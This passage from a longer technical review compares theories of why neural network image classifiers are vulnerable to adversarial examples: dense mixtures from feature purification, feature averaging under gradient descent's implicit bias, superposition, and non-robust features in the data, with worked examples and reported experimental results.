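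Visualizations of single units provide some of the information missing from the cosine. Microsoft Research reports that images representing what single units in a deep residual network respond to look cleaner after adversarial training. Perturbations that fool the cleanly trained network look like random noise, while those that fool the adversarially trained network look more structured. Both changes are in the direction the theory predicts. But "dense" in the theory means spread over many features, and nobody knows the true list of features for photographs, so a pattern that looks like noise in pixels could be a combination of a few features that people do not recognize.

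Allen-Zhu and Li also checked whether real images fit the sparse-coding model. They rebuilt images as weighted sums of the features a network had learned, with a penalty for using more features, and a small share of the features was enough to produce recognizable copies. This supports the assumption that images contain few features at a time. It does not test the mixture calculation's assumptions that the features are perpendicular, that they occur independently, or that the label is the sign of a weighted sum of them. If some features tended to occur together, each unit's gradient would be weighted toward the features that usually appear with its own, and the added direction would no longer be a plain multiple of Mw*.

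### Why the same perturbation should fool other networks

The dense mixture can explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which random weights cannot. Its direction, Mw*, depends on the data and labels, not on the initial weights. Two networks with unrelated initial weights will therefore learn the same mixture if they train on the same task, even on separate samples of data. An attacker who finds this direction in one network can use it against the other.

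In the example, the gradient of the cleanly trained network at any input is the sum of the weights of its active units. The main features contribute a vector of length √k ≈ 5, and the mixtures contribute one of length k²/√d ≈ 8. A second network trained on the same task would have the same two vectors, so the two networks' gradients would almost coincide. For two random networks like those discussed earlier, the cosine between the gradients was only about 0.018.

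The mixture's contribution is also nearly the same at every input, so a single perturbation, with its sign chosen according to the label, should fool one network on most inputs. It should also fool other networks, unlike Bubeck and colleagues' shared direction for random networks.

The theory also fits Goodfellow and colleagues' finding that deep and linear classifiers tend to assign the same wrong digit to an adversarial example. If every hidden unit contains a weak copy of the linear classifier, a perturbation along the mixture should cause both models to make the same mistake.

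Transfer supports the theory less than this match suggests. Any account that traces the shared weakness to the data, including that of Ilyas and colleagues, predicts some transfer. The sparse-coding model also predicts too much transfer. Taken literally, it implies that nearly every attack on one network should work on every other network trained for the same task, but attacks on real image networks often fail to transfer. A distinctive prediction would be that the common part of the perturbation combines very many features, each of which is harmless to perturb alone.

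### How far the theory reaches

Allen-Zhu and Li write in an abstract on a Microsoft web page that adversarial examples "are due to" the accumulation of dense mixtures, but in the abstract of the full paper they call the mixtures "one of the causes". The weaker wording suits the evidence better, because the theorems cover one family of artificial tasks and the experiments do not measure how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from mixtures.

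The proofs apply to two-layer networks, but the image experiments used deep ones. In a deep network, the second layer receives the first layer's outputs, and nobody has shown that those outputs follow a sparse-coding model with perpendicular features. Microsoft Research calls the findings "still very provisional". It mentions a possible extension to "hierarchical" purification in deeper networks and notes that natural images have much richer structure than sparsity, so mixtures in real networks may have properties besides density.

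Thresholds make the robust solution possible because they let a unit ignore small amounts of its feature. They also help each unit settle on a single feature in the first phase. Allen-Zhu and Li set the thresholds by hand and raise them on a schedule, which ensures that the network ends this phase close to the robust solution, differing from it only by the mixtures. A network that had to learn its own thresholds might fail earlier, for instance by combining several features in one unit. The theorems do not establish how often gradient descent would reach the same point without hand-set thresholds.

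The choice of perpendicular features also excludes superposition, which requires overlapping directions.

### Later uses and a conflicting result

Allen-Zhu and Li follow gradient descent from a particular kind of start. *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) makes the result less dependent on one training procedure by analysing the solutions that minimize the adversarial loss. It finds that the hidden units in these solutions also tend to pick out one feature or a few, and it extends the argument to contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels to give similar representations to altered versions of the same input. Once the hidden units are pure in this way, ordinary training on clean data for a new task is enough to produce a robust classifier, which would explain why networks can inherit robustness from an earlier stage of training.

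In the paper's model, the exact activation function matters little as long as it screens out small inputs, and extra layers do no harm if the first layer has purified the features. Sparsity is essential, however, because an attacker exploits a mixture by changing features that are absent from the input. If every feature were always present, all of them would contribute to the adversarial loss anyway, and purifying the units would bring no benefit. The theory therefore applies to real inputs only if most features are inactive in each one.

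Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, used dense mixtures to explain why adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, which the original theory does not predict. They assume that each class has two features, either of which is enough to recognize it. In their example, 60% of a class's images contain both features, 20% contain only the first and 20% only the second. If a network has already learned the first feature, learning the second always reduces the clean error, because the network can then classify the 20% of images that contain only the second. Under attack, the second feature also brings a new mixture, which adversarial training has not yet had time to remove.

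Zhou and Pei quantify this trade-off. Under attack, learning the second feature raises the probability of the correct class from 0 to about 0.20 on images that contain only that feature, but lowers it from about 0.53 to 0.21 on images that contain both. Because images with both features are three times as common, learning the second feature raises the average robust error by about 0.15. Adversarial training therefore does not push the network to learn it, and the network remains unable to classify some clean images.

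This mechanism is plausible, but the result depends on values that Zhou and Pei chose for illustration, with a strength of 3 for the combined mixture and 1 for the feature itself. They also describe k as the number of classes, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's model it is the number of features present in an input, so the size of the mixture does not carry over between the two settings. Zhou and Pei's remedy, which uses a cleanly trained network to guide adversarial training, improved both clean and robust accuracy on standard image datasets, but better guidance could help for reasons unrelated to mixtures.

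According to the purification theory, adversarial training keeps every feature and removes only the mixtures. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, challenges this more directly, finding that adversarial training can discard whole features. Elimadi trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them, with 30 of the features scaled by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. At all four sparsity levels tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features. The cleanly trained network kept all 100 at two of those levels.

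The two results conflict less than they seem to, because they assume features of different sizes relative to the attack. Elimadi set the perturbation radius at a tenth of the average input length, or about 1 or a little more. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the attacker can erase or forge it, and representing it does not help a network under attack. In the sparse-coding model, every feature that is present has a size of at least 1/√k, and Theorem 5.3 applies only to radii below that. Allen-Zhu and Li thus left out features that are individually too weak to survive an attack. Real images may well contain both kinds, in which case adversarial training would purify the strong features and drop the weak ones. Dropping the weak ones could account for some of the clean accuracy that adversarially trained networks lose.

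## The view that gradient descent averages features that should stay separate

Allen-Zhu and Li set their network's thresholds by hand, and each hidden unit learned one main feature. When a network learns its own thresholds, gradient descent can leave its units with no main feature. If each class consists of several well-separated clusters, the units learn to detect the average of all the clusters in a class. Such a network classifies new inputs almost perfectly, but perturbations much smaller than the distance between clusters can make it misclassify them. Robust networks can fit the same data, so this feature averaging is an implicit bias of gradient descent.

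### What long training converges to

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−q)), where q = y·f(x), y is the correct label of x (+1 or −1), and q is positive if the network classifies x correctly. This loss falls as q grows but never reaches zero. Even after the network classifies every training example correctly, training can still reduce the loss by enlarging the weights, so the weights grow without limit, and the predictions depend only on the direction in which the weights grow.

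Lyu and Li, and Ji and Telgarsky, identified this direction for a family of networks that includes two-layer ReLU networks. They studied gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once every training example is classified correctly, the weights θ converge in direction to a solution of the first-order conditions (the KKT conditions) for this problem:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i.

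Training tends towards the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of 1. The conditions also hold at some points that are not minima, so training may not find the smallest such weights.

The conditions restrict what a hidden unit can look like. Suppose unit j outputs max(0, wⱼ · x + bⱼ), multiplied by an output weight vⱼ. Then

wⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ xᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σ λᵢ yᵢ,

where both sums run over the training examples at which the unit is active. The numbers λᵢ are never negative, and they are zero for every example whose margin exceeds 1. A unit's weights are therefore a weighted sum of training examples.

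For a linear classifier with no constant term, maximizing this margin also puts the decision boundary as far as possible from the nearest training example. In two-layer ReLU networks, however, the two aims can conflict, as Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*.

### Two radii that differ by the square root of the number of clusters

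Vardi and colleagues considered m training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They built a robust network by hand, with one hidden unit per example and thresholds that keep each unit at zero on all the other examples. Changing this network's answer on any training example takes a perturbation of order √d. No network could do much better, because the examples are only about √(2d) apart. But every network that satisfies the margin conditions can be fooled on all the training examples by a single, far smaller perturbation of length about √(d/m), added or subtracted according to the label.

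This theorem covers only training examples, and the training set must be smaller than the input dimension. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by replacing the single points with k clusters. The cluster centres μ₁, …, μₖ have length √d and are nearly uncorrelated, every cluster belongs to one of two classes, and each class has a fixed share of the clusters. Frei and colleagues proved three things about this data:

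- Every network that satisfies the margin conditions classifies new inputs almost perfectly, even if the training set contains only slightly more than k examples.
- A perturbation along Σ yⱼ μⱼ, of length about √(d/k), fools every such network on almost every new input.
- A two-layer ReLU network with one unit per cluster is just as accurate and withstands every perturbation up to √d/8.

The gap between the fragile and robust radii therefore grows as √k, regardless of the network's width. The attack direction depends only on the data, so the same perturbation works against every network that training could converge to. Like the dense mixture, it points along a label-weighted sum of all the data features.

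This fragility is avoidable on the same data. If the clusters are tight, a nearest-neighbour classifier withstands perturbations of order √d. Such a classifier learns no features and gives each input the label of the closest training example.

### A worked case with ten clusters

Suppose there are ten perpendicular centres, five in each class, and all lengths are divided by √d so that each centre has length 1. An averaging network needs only two units. The first adds up the input's components along the five positive centres, and the second does the same for the five negative centres. The network's output is the first sum minus the second. At a positive centre, the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

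An attacker can subtract 0.1 along each positive centre and add 0.1 along each negative one. The first unit's output falls to 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the second unit's rises to 0.5, and the two outputs cancel. The perturbation's length is √(10 × 0.01) = 1/√k ≈ 0.32. Nine of its ten components lie along clusters that the input doesn't belong to.

If each centre instead has its own unit with a threshold of 0.25, then under the same attack the unit for the input's own cluster still outputs 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65, and the other nine output nothing. To cancel the output, the attacker has to move the input halfway to a centre of the other class, a distance of √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71.

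Robustness requires separate features and also some way to ignore small responses, such as thresholds. Without thresholds, the attacker can cancel the outputs by subtracting 1/6 along the input's own centre and adding 1/6 along each of the five opposing centres. This perturbation has a length of only 0.41.

The margin conditions work against both requirements. Ignoring thresholds, a network's total weight is the sum of |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ over its units. To give every centre a margin of 1, the averaging network needs a total weight of at least 2√5 ≈ 4.5, while the network with separate units needs at least 10.

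The conditions also keep thresholds tiny. The formula for bⱼ is the formula for wⱼ with 1 in place of xᵢ. At an input of the original length, each training example from the same cluster adds about d times its coefficient to the unit's weighted sum, but only the coefficient itself to bⱼ. If the clusters contribute about equally, the threshold is at most about k/d of the unit's response. With ten clusters and d = 3,072, this limit is about 0.3%, whereas the robust network in this example used a threshold of 25%.

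### How gradient descent arrives at the average

The margin theorems describe where training ends, but not how it gets there or exactly which solution it reaches. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) conjectured that a ReLU network with small starting weights converges to the averaging network. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this for a slightly different set-up by following gradient descent over a finite number of steps.

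In their set-up, half the hidden units have a fixed positive output weight and the other half a fixed negative one. The random starting weights are so small that the first gradient step largely determines each unit's direction. The noise in each cluster is about as large as the centre, so a positive unit starts out active on some examples from every cluster. The first step adds the positive ones among these to the unit's weights and subtracts the negative ones. After that, every positive example activates every positive unit, so each unit's weights would keep moving towards all five positive clusters in the worked case.

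The pushes from the clusters also stay equal. If the network did worse on one cluster, the loss there would have a steeper gradient, and that cluster would push harder until the network did as well on it as on the others. Every positive unit therefore ends up close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres. The network's robust accuracy is almost zero against perturbations of radius about √(d/k).

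The proof assumes that d grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, which for ten clusters would mean about ten billion dimensions if the constants are ignored. But Li and colleagues observed averaging with ten clusters in only 3,072 dimensions, and it persisted when they increased the training set from 1,000 to 50,000 examples, allowed the centres to differ in length, or made them slightly correlated. Stronger correlation may favour averaging even more. In a related regression problem, Simsek (2025), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, found a sharp correlation threshold above which the average of several features becomes a stable solution.

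### Do more detailed labels keep the features apart?

The labels used to train the averaging network don't distinguish one positive cluster from another. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the cluster instead of the class, then added up its predicted probabilities within each class. They proved that each hidden unit aligns with a single centre and that the resulting two-class network is robust up to a radius of order √d. Examples from other clusters in the same class now push a unit's response down instead of up. The softmax, which turns the outputs into probabilities, takes the place of the thresholds.

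Cluster labels don't guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that predicts the clusters almost perfectly but is fragile at √(d/k), because each of its units combines its own centre with the sum of all the centres in its class. Gradient descent on the cluster labels does not reach this network, so its implicit bias can lead, on the same inputs, to a fragile network under one set of labels and a robust one under another.

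Two networks were trained to sort CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes. The first learned only the group labels. The second learned all ten classes, and its scores were then combined by group. The second network was more robust to projected gradient descent attacks. Learning the individual classes also made networks more robust when the task was to sort handwritten digits into odd and even.

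This result fits the theory but supports it only modestly, since richer labels could improve robustness in other ways. Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already train on ten labels and are still fragile. If averaging explains their fragility, it must happen among finer features within each class, and nobody has identified those features.

Li and colleagues also tried adversarial training on their artificial data. It moved the units part of the way towards single clusters, but not as far as cluster labels did. The most effective training radius was 40. This is close to the halfway distance in the worked case, 0.71, which scales to about 39 because the centres in the artificial data have length √3,072 ≈ 55.

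### A different activation function reaches the robust network

Min and Vidal changed the activation function and kept the two-class labels. In their network, hidden unit j outputs

max(0, wⱼ · x)^p / ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1),

which is an ordinary ReLU unit when p = 1. For an input of length 1, the output equals the ReLU output multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between the input and the weights, so a higher p penalizes poor alignment.

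The exponent p affects which direction a unit turns towards early in training. While the weights are small, each active example pulls on a unit with a strength proportional to cos^(p−1) of the angle between the example and the unit. With p = 1, all active examples pull equally, and the unit turns towards the class average. With p = 3, the pull is proportional to the squared cosine. If a unit starts with a cosine of 0.04 to one cluster centre and 0.02 to another, the nearer centre pulls four times as hard. This advantage grows as the unit turns towards the nearer centre, and the unit ends up detecting only that cluster.

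The exponent also acts like a threshold by suppressing small responses. In the worked example, cubing reduces a response of 0.1 to 0.001, so ten separate units with cubed outputs withstand perturbations up to 0.71 instead of 0.41. Cubing the outputs of the two averaging units would not help, because they would still cancel at a perturbation of 0.32.

In 2024 Min and Vidal proved only the early turning, for training data consisting of the exact centres, and supported the rest with experiments. They proved convergence a year later in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025). For p > 2 and tight clusters, they showed that gradient flow on clean data learns a classifier with a robust radius close to √2/2 ≈ 0.71 times the centres' length, the maximum for any accurate classifier. The proof uses squared loss and small starting weights, and requires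 each unit to begin clearly nearer to one centre than to the others. Random weights in high dimensions don't meet this last condition, but in the experiments they led to the same network after a slower start.

These results undermine the claim that clean feature learning is sufficient for vulnerability whenever a robust solution exists. Both networks start with small weights, and in both the hidden units turn towards directions in the data, but one ends up fragile and the other nearly as robust as possible. They differ in which features they learn and how they respond to weak ones. Feature averaging therefore supports the narrower claim that some common forms of feature learning produce vulnerability, and is a clear example of feature learning shaping vulnerability.

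However, this robustness is easily lost. Min and Vidal trained an otherwise similar network without the division by ‖wⱼ‖^(p−1), and it ended up fragile. It can represent the same functions as the robust network, since its output weights can absorb the missing factor, so the difference must come partly from the path that training takes through the weights. A four-layer ReLU network and a network with tanh units were also fragile.

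Some evidence comes from real data. Networks that sorted handwritten digits into odd and even became more robust as p increased, and slightly more accurate on clean images. But their units did not learn individual digits, so the separation of clusters that explains robustness in the theory cannot fully explain it here. Min and Vidal suggest that a higher p preserves more distinct patterns within each class, and they found that hidden representations varied in more directions when p was higher.

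### Do the long-time theorems cover lazy networks?

The theorems of Vardi and colleagues and of Frei and colleagues hold for any starting weights. Read literally, they include networks that begin training in the lazy regime, so one might conclude that lazy and feature-learning networks are equally fragile on clustered data.

That would be a mistake, because a network trained on the logistic loss does not stay lazy forever. Its weights keep growing until the linear approximation fails. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) calculates when this happens in a simplified D-layer linear network, where each unit connects to only one unit in the next layer. With starting weights of size α, the network behaves like a kernel machine until the training loss falls to about exp(−α^D), up to a constant in the exponent. For two layers and α = 10, that is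 e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. Some of the limiting behaviour appeared only at losses well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

The margin theorems apply to a network that starts lazy only after it has stopped being lazy, and by then the loss is far smaller than any real training run reaches. With squared loss, which can reach zero, a sufficiently lazy network stays lazy throughout, but the margin theorems don't cover that loss. Frei and colleagues place their results in the feature-learning regime. The results of Li and colleagues and the convergence proof of Min and Vidal don't require extreme training times, but both assume small starting weights, so neither compares feature learning with lazy training.

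As a rough comparison, if the 1/√d radius that Wang and colleagues proved for lazy networks held at d = 3,072, it would be about 0.018, compared with 0.32 for the averaging network. Averaging would then be a large improvement on lazy training, though its radius would still be well below 0.71.

An experiment by Min and Vidal supports the same conclusion. They trained their modified network with p = 3 on data with 20 clusters, from either small or large random initial weights. Both versions classified the training data perfectly, but only the one with small initial weights became robust. The data lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, and each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to a unit's weights. Training therefore hardly changes the random weights outside that subspace, and an attacker can exploit them. The network that kept more of its random initial weights was the less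 robust one, but large initial weights do not prove that training was lazy, and Min and Vidal did not test for that.

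## The view that storing more features than dimensions creates vulnerability

The superposition account attributes vulnerability to a layer having fewer dimensions than features, whereas in the purification and averaging accounts the network could represent a robust solution but gradient descent doesn't find it. A layer with m units has only m mutually perpendicular directions, so if it represents more than m features, some of their directions must overlap. Each feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can add up many of these slight activations.

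Networks can tolerate the overlap because most features are absent from most inputs. Suppose a layer stores two nonnegative features, a and b, in the single number a − b. These features point in exactly opposite directions, so they form an antipodal pair. One ReLU unit can read a from a − b, and another can read b from b − a. They make mistakes only when both features are present, which is rare if the features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that ReLU units recover two such features almost perfectly as they become sparser, while any linear readout misses at least half of each feature's variance.

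### How tiny activations add up

Write a layer's activations as h = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ is the amount of feature i in the input and vᵢ is its direction, with length 1. The next layer reads feature j by projecting h onto vⱼ:

vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j.

The first term is the correct value and the sum is interference.

If a network stores 10,000 features in 2,000 dimensions, the squared overlap between two feature directions averages at least 0.0004, however the network arranges them. A typical overlap is therefore about +0.02 or −0.02. When an ordinary input contains 100 features, each of size 1, and the next layer reads a feature that is absent, it receives 100 contributions of about ±0.02. These mostly cancel, leaving about √100 × 0.02 = 0.2, which a threshold of 0.5 almost always removes.

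Now an attacker changes each of the other 9,999 features by 0.005, upwards if its overlap with the target is positive and downwards if negative. Instead of cancelling, the contributions add up to 9,999 × 0.005 × 0.02 ≈ 1, so the next layer reads an absent feature as fully present, although no feature has changed by more than 0.5% of its normal size. If the features are perpendicular in the input, the perturbation has a length of about 0.5, compared with 10 for the input.

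If features did not overlap, the attacker would have to add the target feature itself, which takes a perturbation of length 1 and changes what the input contains. Superposition therefore makes the attack harder to notice but only cuts the required length by about half. For n evenly spread features in m dimensions, that length is 1/√(n/m − 1), which depends only on the ratio of features to dimensions. A much smaller perturbation would work only if the ratio were much higher or if errors built up from layer to layer.

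### Evidence from small models

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) first proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that superposition, or storing more features than dimensions, creates vulnerability. They trained a small network to compress a list of features and then reconstruct it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Without superposition, the row of WᵀW that reconstructs the first feature is (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, it is more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), and an attacker can use the small entries. More training data would not remove these entries, because overlapping directions are the best solution even with unlimited sparse data.

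When the attacker could use a perturbation a tenth as long as the average input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, closely following the number of features per dimension. The readout formula suggests why. If the feature directions are evenly spread and have length 1, the squared length of each row of WᵀW equals n/m. Ignoring thresholds, the squared error that an attacker can cause in one feature therefore grows in proportion to n/m. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability is explained by superposition.

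Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition, the storing of more features than dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. They trained 30 models to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions, and controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent, from 0 to 90%. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the models arranged their features in antipodal pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but one possible reason is that a feature in an antipodal pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker can't combine many small overlaps.

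Changing the sparsity also changes the data, so the trend could have another cause. Gorton and Lewis reply that sparser inputs should make attacks harder, because more ReLU units output zero and block the attacker's gradient. They also trained models adversarially at each sparsity level, which changes superposition without changing the underlying data. These models had fewer features per dimension, with about half the typical overlap between features, and were less vulnerable.

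The second reply is weaker than the first. Adversarial training is designed to reduce vulnerability, so the fall in superposition that accompanies it could be a side effect. It could come from dropping weak features, for instance, as Elimadi found. Many of the adversarially trained models were also more robust than expected from their level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are safer than others.

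### Predicting the attack from the overlaps

The role of the arrangement is easier to study in a classifier. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues divided each input into k blocks of numbers, one per class, and defined the true class as the one whose block had the largest sum. A linear network compressed the input into m dimensions, fewer than k, and then computed a score for each class. Because the rule for the true class is exact, the researchers could check whether a perturbation had changed it.

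Let E be the matrix that compresses the input and w_c the direction from which the network reads class c. A perturbation δ changes the lead of target class t over source class s by (w_t − w_s) · Eδ. For a fixed length of δ, this change is largest when

δ ∝ Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

After training, the network read each class c from roughly the same direction, w_c, that it used to store it. The best attack for turning class s into class t therefore changes the inputs for any third class c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s). Suppose w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and the attacker wants to turn class 1 into class 2. If w₃ = (1, 1)/√2, the product is zero and the attack doesn't change class 3's inputs. If w₃ = (1, −1)/√2, the product is −√2, so the attacker gains by reducing the evidence for class 3, even though class 3 is neither the original class nor the target.

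Attacks found by projected gradient descent closely matched the direction the formula predicts. Their average cosine similarity with it was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. But the formula holds for any linear network, including one whose directions are all perpendicular, so this match does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

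The experiments that varied the amount of superposition are more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks changed its answer without also changing the true class. With fewer dimensions than classes, robust accuracy fell:

| Dimensions | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
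|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Because the number of classes also rises within each row, those results alone can't rule out that more features simply give an attacker more to work with. Comparing rows counts against this explanation, since robust accuracy was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11.1% with eight classes in two. Stevinson and colleagues also forced one class direction to stay perpendicular to all the others, and attacks between the remaining classes then left that class's inputs unchanged.

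Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Several models discussed earlier are vulnerable without it, including logistic regression, which has no hidden features to overlap. "Sufficient" here means that superposition can make a network vulnerable without another cause, though not all superposition is equally harmful, as the antipodal dip shows.

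Overlap doesn't require feature learning either. Random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically overlap by 1/√2,000 ≈ 0.022, slightly more than the minimum of 0.02 in the worked case. A random network that compresses its input therefore has interference too. Training affects which features the network keeps and which of them overlap.

### When attacks transfer

The formula gives the same attack for two networks whose arrangements of directions differ only by a rotation, because rotating E and every w_c together leaves Eᵀ(w_t − w_s) unchanged. Attacks should therefore transfer between networks with similar arrangements but not between networks with different ones.

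Stevinson and colleagues tested this by changing which inputs tended to be active together. When inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. Linking the classes in pairs raised the rate to 33%. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred. Attacks on real networks transfer only some of the time, which fits these varying rates better than the nearly complete transfer that the sparse-coding model implies.

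### How interference differs from a dense mixture

A row such as (1, ε, −ε, ε, …) looks much like a hidden unit with a main feature and a dense mixture. In both cases, an attacker makes tiny changes to many irrelevant features. But the causes differ. *Feature Purification* attributes the mixture to gradient descent itself, and overlap cannot be the source because the features in Allen-Zhu and Li's model are perpendicular.

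The two accounts disagree about whether adding dimensions would help. Enough extra dimensions would remove the need for superposition, but dense mixtures form even when a network has dimensions to spare. The accounts also disagree about whether robustness requires losing useful features. A network without dense mixtures fits clean data just as well, whereas one that avoids superposition must give up some features. Superposition therefore offers a reason why adversarial training reduces clean accuracy, which the original purification theory does not.

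An attack that activates many features at once is consistent with both accounts, and both mechanisms could operate in the same network. To tell them apart, researchers would also need to measure the overlaps between features or change the number of dimensions.

### Image classifiers with and without a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, and inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the scores changed for classes other than the original and the target, and compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class directions. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

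On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual pushes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. On CIFAR-100, with 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. Part of this pattern follows from the geometry, because in a two-dimensional layer any shift towards one class and away from another leaves little freedom in how the other eight class scores change.

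The pattern also appeared without an inserted layer. With stronger weight decay, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variation in a network's final representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary regularization may create vulnerability by accident. But the correlation concerns which classes an attack disturbs, not how often attacks succeed.

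Attack success rates support the view much less. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, widening the narrow layer from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack at a radius of 2/255 rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%, and accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar damage rose from 50.2% to 77.2%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. The results also suggest that overlap in the last layer shapes the attacks but has little effect on whether they succeed. Superposition in earlier layers could still matter, since widening the last one may not remove it.

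### Measuring superposition inside real networks

Nobody can yet directly set the amount of superposition throughout a real network, or even measure it exactly, because the true features are unknown. Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which learn a long list of directions and rebuild a network's activations from a few of them at a time. They expected the activations to be harder to rebuild when a network packs in more features.

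Gorton and Lewis used autoencoders to rebuild the activations of several versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that had been through adversarial training at different strengths. With the same number of directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than reduced superposition. Another possible explanation is that the more robust networks' activations vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to rebuild whether or not the features overlap.

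They also counted how many of the learned directions were active. In the last stage of the network, projected gradient descent attacks raised the average number active from 126 to 351, which is consistent with an attack that works through many features at once. A one-step attack raised it only to 128.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, and found that it does not always do so. They measured each feature's share pᵢ of the total activity in a sparse autoencoder and calculated an effective number of features, exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ). Four equally active features count as 4, but if one accounts for 97% of the activity and the others for 1% each, they count as about 1.2.

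In small networks that separated two classes, adversarial training raised this number up to twofold. With ten classes, the number often fell, by up to 60%. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose up to fourfold in the deepest ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to drop some features.

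These results count against the claim that networks become robust by reducing superposition, but they don't show that interference is harmless. The effective number of features also rises when activity spreads more evenly over the same features, and it doesn't measure how much the features' directions overlap. A network could represent more features and still arrange them so that the overlaps are less useful to an attacker.

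### Does the view wrongly predict that narrow networks are fragile?

Critics of the superposition account point to the effect of network width. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained more than 1,200 image networks and found that deep, narrow ones were more robust than shallow, wide ones that used the same amount of computation. If the superposition account were right, the deep, narrow networks should have been less robust, because a narrow layer has fewer dimensions for its features.

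The prediction assumes that every layer must hold the same number of features. But a deeper network can spread its features over more layers, so a narrow layer need not be more crowded than a wide one. The comparison changes both depth and width, and depth may improve robustness for other reasons. All the networks were adversarially trained, which affects how many features a network keeps, so the result does little to explain why clean training produces fragile networks.

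Other studies of width also report mixed results. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that narrowing the last stage of an adversarially trained network can improve its robustness, while narrowing the earlier stages harms it. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) separates robust accuracy into correct predictions and stable ones, and finds that wider networks are not better in both respects. The rule that more dimensions mean more robustness is therefore wrong, but the superposition account implies it only if the number of features stays fixed.

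The vision-transformer experiment comes closer to a fair test, because it used clean training and changed the width of a single layer while keeping the number of classes fixed. Widening the layer greatly reduced the overlap between classes but barely improved robustness. This result challenges the claim that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples more seriously than the comparison between deep and wide networks does.

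## The view that fragile predictive patterns lie in the data

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial vulnerability to non-robust features, which are fragile but predictive patterns in the data. Clean training rewards only accuracy, so it favours a faint texture as much as a pair of ears if both predict the label equally well. Explanations based on random weights, dense mixtures, averaging and superposition instead place the weakness inside the network.

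"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature's usefulness is the average of y·f(x). Its robust usefulness is the average of the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) that an attacker can reach with a perturbation δ within the allowed radius. A useful feature is non-robust if its robust usefulness is negative.

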